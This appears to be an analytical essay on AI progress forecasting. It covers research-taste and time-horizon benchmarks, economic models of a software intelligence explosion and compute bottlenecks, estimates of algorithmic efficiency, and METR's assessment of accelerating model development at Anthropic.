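Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast on 10 November that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. The group changed its forecast mainly because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic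 in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past.

The group also tried several simpler methods. Extrapolating the trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Extrapolating people's reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the new forecasts are moving in the right direction. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

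METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats coding and taste as a single skill. It criticises the AI Futures Model for depending too much on time horizons. One setting, which controls whether horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

Separating the two skills still seems right, because they could improve at very different speeds. But forecasters then need a separate estimate for taste, and until October 2026 that estimate came from expert judgement.

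### Coding and optimization

Coding skill is measured much better. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, measured on harder tasks with checkable answers. At one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons grow tenfold a year and would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in just under two years.

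METR also compared the models with skilled people on coding and on optimization, or improving a numerical score such as a program's speed. The models usually did at least as well as the people.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that older models were less impressive on one such task in July. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. METR estimated, very roughly, that each 1% improvement took $2,500 worth of human work, so $10,000 would pay for about 4%. It let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per attempt. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains from two older models turned out to be noise. The competition's maintainer judged about 70% of the models' ideas usable, but many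 were not very original.

Comparing models with people gets more expensive as the models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. If AI's time horizon (the length of the tasks it can complete) grows tenfold in a year, the next set of tasks would take 32,000 hours. A specialist would spend eight working weeks on each task, during which the AI's horizon would grow by another 40%.

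The human times are also hard to interpret. METR bases them on successful attempts, but ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures would lengthen the AI models' horizons by 28–47%. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, who finish sooner, it would underestimate how long those tasks take, and recent progress would be faster than the measured trend. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

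### Measuring research taste

A time horizon doesn't show whether a model fails because it codes badly or because it chooses the wrong experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the two by dividing the work between two agents. The model being tested acted as the researcher. It described each experiment in words, read a report of the results and decided what to try next. The other agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Human researchers worked with the same coding agent, so differences in the results should mostly reflect taste in choosing experiments.

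The test has eight open-ended tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret so that developers can't train models on them. They published one similar task that is not part of the test. In it, the researcher must choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small model learns all nine as well as possible. The text includes 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, and much of it is spam or website menus. A good researcher has to decide early whether to test ways of removing the spam, the balance between languages, or how many times to repeat the Zulu text.

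Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human standard. Each expert first spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field. People and AI models then had the same limits of 40 hours of computing time on one chip and 120 hours in total.

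The main measure compares how much computing time each needed to reach the same score:

efficiency = human's computing time / AI's computing time

Claude Opus 5.5 had an efficiency of 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. At that efficiency, it would need about 17 hours to match what the best human achieved in 40. GPT-4, from 2023, had an efficiency of 0.03. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, including the expert's salary.

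The efficiency of leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The faster trend covers less than a year, and the 95% range for its doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months.

The quality of the models' final results doubled about every 14.6 months throughout the period, with no such acceleration. The two trends are compatible because extra experiments usually bring diminishing returns. For example, if the best human scores 1 and each doubling of computing time adds 0.2, a model that starts level with the human and becomes 16 times as efficient in a year would raise its final score only to 1.8.

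The trend in efficiency matters more for a takeoff if laboratories have many ideas to test and too few chips, because greater efficiency lets them test those ideas sooner. If the next advance requires a result that no amount of ordinary experimenting would produce, the slower trend in final scores is a better guide.

### What the models did well and badly

Claude Fable 5.1 was worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest human researchers measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. This should be fairly easy to correct, since developers could instruct the model to repeat its experiments.

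Good predictions can replace some experiments, so Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the earlier results. They compared the models with a naive guess that each score would match the previous one, and with the best accuracy that random variation allows. By October 2026, models had closed about half the gap between the two. On the current trend they would close 90% of it by October 2030, which is slow by the standards of a fast takeoff.

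Thinking longer between experiments may save some computing time. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer, it became about 1.4 times as efficient, but the total cost rose by 53%. The true efficiency gain could have been zero, given the uncertainty in the result.

They found no new ideas that might open up a field. They used an AI model to sort 540 of the final submissions by originality, from adjusting a known method to inventing a new component. None included an invention, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. However, none of the human submissions did either. Of these, 20% adjusted known methods, 72% combined them and 8% changed part of one. The test therefore shows that a researcher can do very well on these tasks without inventing anything, but not that people are better at inventing.

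### What the test leaves out

Giving every researcher the same coding agent could have held back the models, which might do better if they could see their own code. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by having Opus 4.8 act as both researcher and coding agent. Its efficiency was almost the same, at 0.80 compared with 0.84 with the shared agent.

A bigger limitation is that someone else has already chosen the problem. The tasks also need only one chip, and scoring an answer usually takes less than ten minutes. By contrast, a laboratory training a leading model may use thousands of chips for months before it learns whether its choices were right.

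On TasteVal, efficiency has recently doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, whereas Kokotajlo's August settings for the AI Futures Model assumed about 8 points. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their 4.6-point figure into the model, the estimated chance that better taste alone would make each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last rose from 51% to 88%. This calculation assumes that the recent trend continues and that the parts of taste they didn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as quickly.

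### Answers that are hard to check

AI developers often train models by giving them many problems and rewarding correct answers, a method called reinforcement learning. It works best when a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It is much harder to reward a model for choosing a good research direction.

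For four of the tasks in TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn did not tell the models how they would score the answers. Without this information, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, either drop could be due to chance. The lower figures may also be unfair to AI, because the human experts used for comparison knew the scoring method.

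METR's November tests included work that needs human judges. Its staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. At scoring philosophical arguments, models did worse than people.

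Human judges also disagree with one another. In Anthropic's TASTE test, an AI sees 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with the answers only 77% of the time. An AI that scored 95% might have better judgement than most researchers, or it might just be good at predicting what these particular researchers prefer.

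The ability to check an answer doesn't explain all the differences. At OpenAI, agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but 35% of those that involved launching one. They succeeded in 25% of tasks that involved writing the software that runs finished models, although programmers can test such software. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis, compared with 43% for building research infrastructure. Real programming tasks often depend on a large, unfamiliar system, which could be as much of an obstacle as the lack of a clear answer.

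The agents are still improving quickly at this work. From March to October, OpenAI's success rates rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks twice as long. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that the length of task the agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

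Mathematics shows how much AI can do when answers are checkable, and how uneven the results can still be. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them, which is extraordinary for research problems but leaves about 90% without a result.

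Many of the successes were easy to identify because about 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer could check. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error. If the model had instead proposed 4,000 ways to train a better AI, and 372 of them worked, the laboratory would have had to test them on its chips to find out which.

### Experiments with programmers

Even people who use AI every day can misjudge how much it helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by about 20%.

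This result is weak evidence about the AI of late 2026, which is far more capable. It is still a good reason for caution about surveys in which researchers estimate their own productivity, including the ones forecasters extrapolate from.

METR began a larger trial later in 2025. Programmers returning from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, though both results were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because programmers had become reluctant to do some tasks without AI and left them out of the trial. If AI halves the time for half of a programmer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, a trial of only the rest will find no benefit.

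The programmers also used several agents at once, which made time harder to measure. If two agents work on separate tasks during the same three hours, adding up the times for each task gives six hours, although the programmer has both results after three. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions other approaches, such as analysing the records that coding agents leave.

### Work that the measures miss

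Success rates usually leave out the time people spend checking and repairing an agent's work. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents sometimes appear to have finished a task but leave mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct. Suppose a researcher gives an agent ten four-hour tasks and it completes five. The researcher spends half an hour checking each result, spends another two hours trying to repair each failure, and then does those five tasks by hand. The total is 35 hours, compared with 40 without the agent, so a 50% success rate saves only about 12% of the researcher's time.

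Company figures also cover only the tasks researchers choose to give agents. If researchers keep the hardest decisions for themselves, the agents' success rate could reach 100% while people still decide what the lab works on.

Short tests are especially bad at measuring rare successes. A researcher who has one brilliant idea a year but is otherwise average would look average in almost every 40-hour test. Some ideas also help only very large models, so they would fail a test on one chip. Testing an AI's judgement about such ideas would mean letting it choose how to train a leading model, and few laboratories would accept that cost just for a test.

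## How the components combine in AI research

An AI that chooses experiments twice as well will not double the pace of AI research if it has to wait for chips, or for a person to do a task it can't. To work out how much a gain in one component would speed up research, economists model how all the inputs combine. The simplest models use a single number for everything an AI can do.

### A single measure of software

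Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine a company where AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. In their simplest example, progress comes from papers, and the company starts with one AI researcher. Each researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the company's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. The next doubling takes six papers because the easy ideas have gone, and the one after that takes 18. The three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows.

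If each doubling instead requires only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Progress speeds up, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after eight months.

The number of AI researchers doubles every time, so progress speeds up whenever the number of papers needed less than doubles. Eth and Davidson express this with r, the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. An explosion happens if r is above 1, and the time between doublings changes like this:

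next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes 30 days, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare that gain to a year of recent progress from software and hardware combined. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the formula reaches infinity in less than twelve weeks.

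Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast algorithms improve with how fast the human research effort grows. Epoch AI's central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of planning under constraints), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson settle on about 1 to 4 for AI software, because most of these figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run. They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, because the past gains came while computing power was growing quickly, and in a software explosion it would not grow. They put the chance of an explosion under these conditions at 30–60%.

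Training a new model also takes months, but this seems more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent it, because a company can use part of each gain in training efficiency to shorten the next run. A 30-fold gain could make training three times as fast and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each took 75% as long, they would fit into eight months.

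### How far and how fast software could improve

An explosion in this sense could still be slow or short-lived. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated its size and speed. Their scenario begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This raises research labour 900-fold, but their median estimate is that software progress becomes only 8 times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32 times.

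Most of the 900-fold gain disappears because parallel researchers duplicate one another's work and share the same chips for experiments. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, with their median settings, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8. Having each one think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a total of about 15. They chose a median speedup below 15 partly because weaker AI would already have made some of the easy improvements.

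For r, they use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. They start from the image recognition estimate of 1.4, raise it to 4 to include new capabilities and improvements after training, then lower it to 1.2, mainly because the chips are fixed and returns should get worse by 2030. Nearly all these adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, so the median is weak evidence that progress would accelerate.

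They also assume that software efficiency has a ceiling, somewhere between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times its starting level, and that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches it. With the median value of r, progress starts to slow about a sixth of the way to the ceiling, measured in doublings. The table gives the chance that software alone would produce a given amount of progress.

| Progress, at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
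|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Recent AI progress came partly from extra computing power. Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of it, so matching three years of that progress through software alone would take six years' worth of software improvements at the recent pace. Three years separated GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, from ChatGPT. Using a rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Davidson and Houlden suggest that six years' worth of software improvements could turn 30,000 expert-level AIs thinking 30 times as fast as people into 30 million superintelligent ones thinking 120 times as fast.

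On these figures, a fast takeoff over a few months is a serious possibility but not the most likely outcome, and one lasting days is very unlikely. The least certain input is the ceiling, which Davidson and Houlden based partly on people's estimates of how much more efficiently than a human brain a machine could learn. One of the two agreed, in the comments on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulated range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

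### Capability and efficiency

A single number for software doesn't show the differences between the tasks that make up research. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering at a leading company 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall speedup is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only one source of progress.

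Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the single-number model lets quantity replace quality without limit. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, replaces the single number with two:

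- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Call it a.
- Efficiency is the amount of research work that AI does per unit of computation on those tasks. Multiplied by the number of chips, it gives the total supply of AI labour, X, measured in human researchers.

"Efficiency" and "capability" have unusual meanings here. An AI that writes better code for the same cost has become more efficient, because it could already write code. Greater speed also mostly improves efficiency. A better memory would raise capability if it let the AI take on month-long projects that only people could do before.

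The model then works in a loop. People and AI divide the tasks between them in the way that produces the most research, R. Research raises the level of AI technology, A:

growth of A per year = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the research less than doubles the rate of progress. The larger β is, the faster ideas become harder to find. Better technology then feeds back into research. With each 1% rise in A, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ% and efficiency rises by η%.

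How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, s, which measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. If s is 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions. Tadepalli assumes it is between 0 and 1, so that tasks are partly replaceable but a scarce one still holds back the rest. With the number of chips and human researchers fixed, a software explosion happens only if both of these are above 1:

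efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − s)β)

Efficiency returns are the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Capability returns are the number of times a ceiling on research doubles. The ceiling is the most research the company could do if AI labour were unlimited:

ceiling = L(1 − a)^(−1/(1 − s))

If s is 0 and AI can do 90% of the tasks, all L human researchers move to the remaining 10%, and research can be at most ten times as fast. If AI can do half the tasks, research can be at most twice as fast.

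Tadepalli's main estimate of s is 0.61, which makes the ceiling much higher because extra work on automated tasks partly compensates for scarce human work. The ceiling is about 6 times the original rate with half the tasks automated and about 370 times with 90% automated. The next table applies the model to a company with 100 human researchers and shows its research output as a multiple of what it would be without AI.

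| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 900 researchers | AI labour worth 9,000 researchers | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 64 | About 370 |
| 99% | 10 | 91 | About 130,000 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, making it ten times as efficient raises research output by less than a third, because the people doing the other half become the bottleneck. In the first column, by contrast, raising capability from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because the chips still supply the work of only 900 researchers, now spread over more tasks. Total research can never exceed what L + X researchers could do, so greater capability cannot make up for a fixed supply of labour.

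### What the estimates imply

Tadepalli estimated both returns from recent trends. Efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. His main estimates are that AI efficiency grows about 2.5-fold each year and research staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. With growth rates measured in logarithms, this gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so he estimated capability from METR's time horizons. He assumed that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon. He then estimated how research work is spread across tasks of different lengths, using 96 tasks that METR had timed with skilled people. On that estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He used METR's figure of one doubling every 131 days since 2023 and attributed 46% of that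 growth to software.

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |

To account for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. In 49% of them, both returns were above 1, which means an explosion. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. Efficiency alone prevented an explosion in 37% of the simulations, and capability alone did so in 7%.

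Only 15 of the 96 tasks used for the capability estimate took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5. Taken literally, the fitted curve implies that the best public models of November 2026, with a 27-hour time horizon, could do about 94% of AI research. That is hard to believe, because OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks. This does not refute the estimate, because Tadepalli uses only the rate at which the human share shrinks. But it suggests that a long time horizon exaggerates how much real work AI can take over.

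He also had to take the value of s from a model of the wider economy, because nobody has measured it for AI research. Even if s were 0, though, the main estimate of capability returns would fall only to about 1.35, and efficiency returns would stay the same.

Efficiency returns just above 1 would also produce a very gradual explosion. If r in Eth and Davidson's formula were 1.07, each doubling would take only about 4% less time than the last. Starting from a doubling time of six months, a thousandfold gain would take about four years, compared with five if the doubling time stayed constant. But if automation first made progress eight times as fast, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, the same gain would take about six months. The initial jump in research effort can therefore affect the length of a takeoff more than whether progress accelerates afterwards.

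Tadepalli's model can't fully represent that jump, because in the model people always keep some share of the tasks. If AI could do everything, the ceiling would disappear and only the condition on efficiency would remain. The model also leaves out most of the benefit of superhuman research taste. An AI that chose research directions far better than any person would count only as more efficient at a task it could already do, like a cheaper AI of ordinary ability.

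### Whether researchers can replace experiments

The biggest omission, which Tadepalli acknowledges, is the computing power that experiments use, because he assumes that chips only run AI researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats experiments, training and running AI researchers as separate uses of computing power. Each could become a bottleneck, as could human labour and data.

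Extra AI researchers will speed up progress a great deal if careful thought can replace experiments, but most of them will wait for chips if it can't. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far thought can replace experiments in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power for research. This differs from Tadepalli's s, which is about research tasks. If Whitfill and Wu's elasticity is above 1, labour can replace computing power well enough for a software explosion to be possible. If it is below 1, fixed computing power eventually limits the research effort. An explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find that a constant number of human researchers could cause one, which Whitfill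 and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies responded by buying much more of it per researcher, computing power and researchers are probably good substitutes. The elasticity of substitution estimated this way was 2.58, well above 1.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's latest model, and estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

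The same records can support both answers. Suppose the price of computation halves relative to wages, and a company buys four times as much of it per researcher. Researchers and computation look like good substitutes, with an elasticity of 2. But suppose the company's models have also become four times as large. Each full-size experiment now costs twice as much relative to wages, and the company still runs as many per researcher as before. It has not replaced experiments with labour, so the elasticity between researchers and full-size experiments looks like zero.

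Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and had to infer some of the wages from job advertisements. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate treats the total amount of computation as what matters, but if that were right, allowing for the size of the latest model should not have changed the answer, and it did.

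The disagreement is about how large experiments have to be. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, so a company with a fixed number of chips could run more and more of them. Whitfill and Wu's second version rules out this benefit, because the latest model also improves when algorithms do, and experiments have to grow to match it.

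Small experiments can be enough for some questions. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth as much computation. If AI researchers became steadily better at drawing conclusions from small experiments, they could ease the compute bottleneck without new chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this kind of advantage could change whether an intelligence explosion is possible only if it keeps growing. The rapid improvement in research taste on TasteVal is some evidence of such growth, although its tasks need only one chip.

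Davidson and Houlden give another reason to expect the bottleneck to be weaker than it looks. They argue that companies have not been able to run more full-size experiments over time, because their models have grown along with their computing power. Software kept improving anyway, so past progress cannot have depended on running more of these experiments. This is a good argument if full-size experiments are what matter. If researchers learned mostly from smaller ones, which did become more numerous, holding the number of chips constant would slow progress much more.

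### How quickly algorithms become more efficient

In Tadepalli's simulations, whether an explosion happens depends more on the growth rate of efficiency than on all the other inputs combined. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the others would remove 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

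The relevant quantity is how quickly the cost of running an AI falls for the same quality of work, after allowing for cheaper chips. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates a 3.2-fold improvement per year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8, based on the prices of open models that reach a fixed score on difficult science questions. Prices for a fixed level of ability fall much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the test, but much of that fall comes from better hardware, changes in pricing and extra computation used in training.

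Most other studies measure the computation needed to train a model to a fixed standard. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that this amount halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) puts models that took different tests on one scale of capability. It estimated faster progress, with algorithms becoming about six times as efficient each year.

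The lowest estimate comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained older kinds of model with and without later inventions. They accounted for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but all but about 2.6-fold came from changes that help more as models get larger. If that is right, much of the past progress in algorithms depended on growing computing power, and further progress might slow sharply once the number of chips was fixed.

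The table converts these rates into efficiency returns. The third column uses Tadepalli's growth rate for research staff. The last column also includes computing power for experiments as a research input, so research effort grows about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold.

| What researchers measured | Gain per year | Returns, staff only | Returns, staff and experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for a fixed capability, across many benchmarks | 6.0 times | 2.1 | 1.6 |
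| Running open models at a fixed score | 3.2 times | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Training image recognition models | 2.5 times | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1 times | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Tadepalli's 1.07 comes from a weighted average of the lower four rates, with half the weight on the cost of running open models. Depending on the study chosen, the answer ranges from a clear explosion to almost no feedback. Counting experiments as an input pushes several of the estimates below 1. The real test would then be even stricter, because the computing power for experiments would not grow during a software explosion.

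Evidence from AI companies suggests that algorithms have recently improved quickly. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far fewer. Eth and Davidson wrote in March 2025 that the largest training runs were already close to that number. Anthropic's models therefore became much more capable without a comparable increase in training computation.

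Kaplan added that public estimates of this computation have usually been too high. If outsiders think a model used four times as much computation as it did, they will think its algorithms are only a quarter as efficient as they are. Their estimates of yearly progress would be too low if these errors have grown over time, but not if the errors have stayed about the same size.

Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argued that companies should track progress by pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. Kaplan's figures show that loss can miss large gains in capability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but scored 130 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and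 o3 were also almost level on loss, but scored 127 and 149. The gains came mostly from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

Studies that hold pretraining loss fixed would count almost none of this as progress, so they probably underestimate how fast AI software as a whole is improving. But Kaplan's evidence is mainly about what models can do for a given amount of training. In Tadepalli's terms, much of that is capability, which already seemed to be growing fast enough. Reasoning models such as o3 also think longer before answering, so they can be both more capable and more expensive to run than an older model.

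AI companies could measure the missing quantity directly by recording, every few months, the least computation any of their models needs to finish the same research tasks to the same standard. If that amount fell sixfold a year while research effort grew at the rate Tadepalli assumes, efficiency would no longer look like the likely obstacle to an explosion, and the main doubt would become whether there are enough chips for experiments.

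## Whether AI progress is already accelerating

If AI already does a large share of AI research, progress at the leading companies should have sped up. Outsiders can't easily check this, because companies keep their newest models and most of their research records private. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its internal data, and METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

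### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they put in as much time as two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

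The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic had estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these models, which finished training between July and October.

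METR also based its overall judgement on evidence that isn't public. Most of the team thought that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more computation every year, but it also did so before October 2025, and steady growth would produce a steady trend. For computation to make the trend steeper, its growth would have had to speed up. METR's finding fits Kaplan's statement that better algorithms have been the main source of recent gains.

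### How reliable the figure is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa points out that it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Because the index has no natural unit, METR also tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. The acceleration then ranged from 1.1 (hardly any) to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

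When METR included models from all developers, progress sped up by a factor of only 1.4. One possible reason is that the earlier scores understated how fast Anthropic was progressing. For example, if its scores appeared to rise by 10 points a year before October 2025 and rose by 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9. If the true earlier rate was 14 points a year, the ratio would be about 1.4. METR also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

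The index also mostly measures tasks that software or a language model can grade. METR warns that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much, Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. For example, an AI could become much better at fixing a program that fails a test without becoming better at deciding which program to write.

METR also gives reasons it might have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's practical effects. Many of the benchmarks are also becoming too easy, so better models score only slightly higher on them.

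More basically, outsiders can't check much of the evidence. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it redacted most of what METR had found most informative. It also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR accepted no payment for the work, but acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. The assessment is still much better evidence than a company's own announcement, because METR saw the data and controlled its own conclusions.

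### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR calls this estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic's researchers disagreed on the share.

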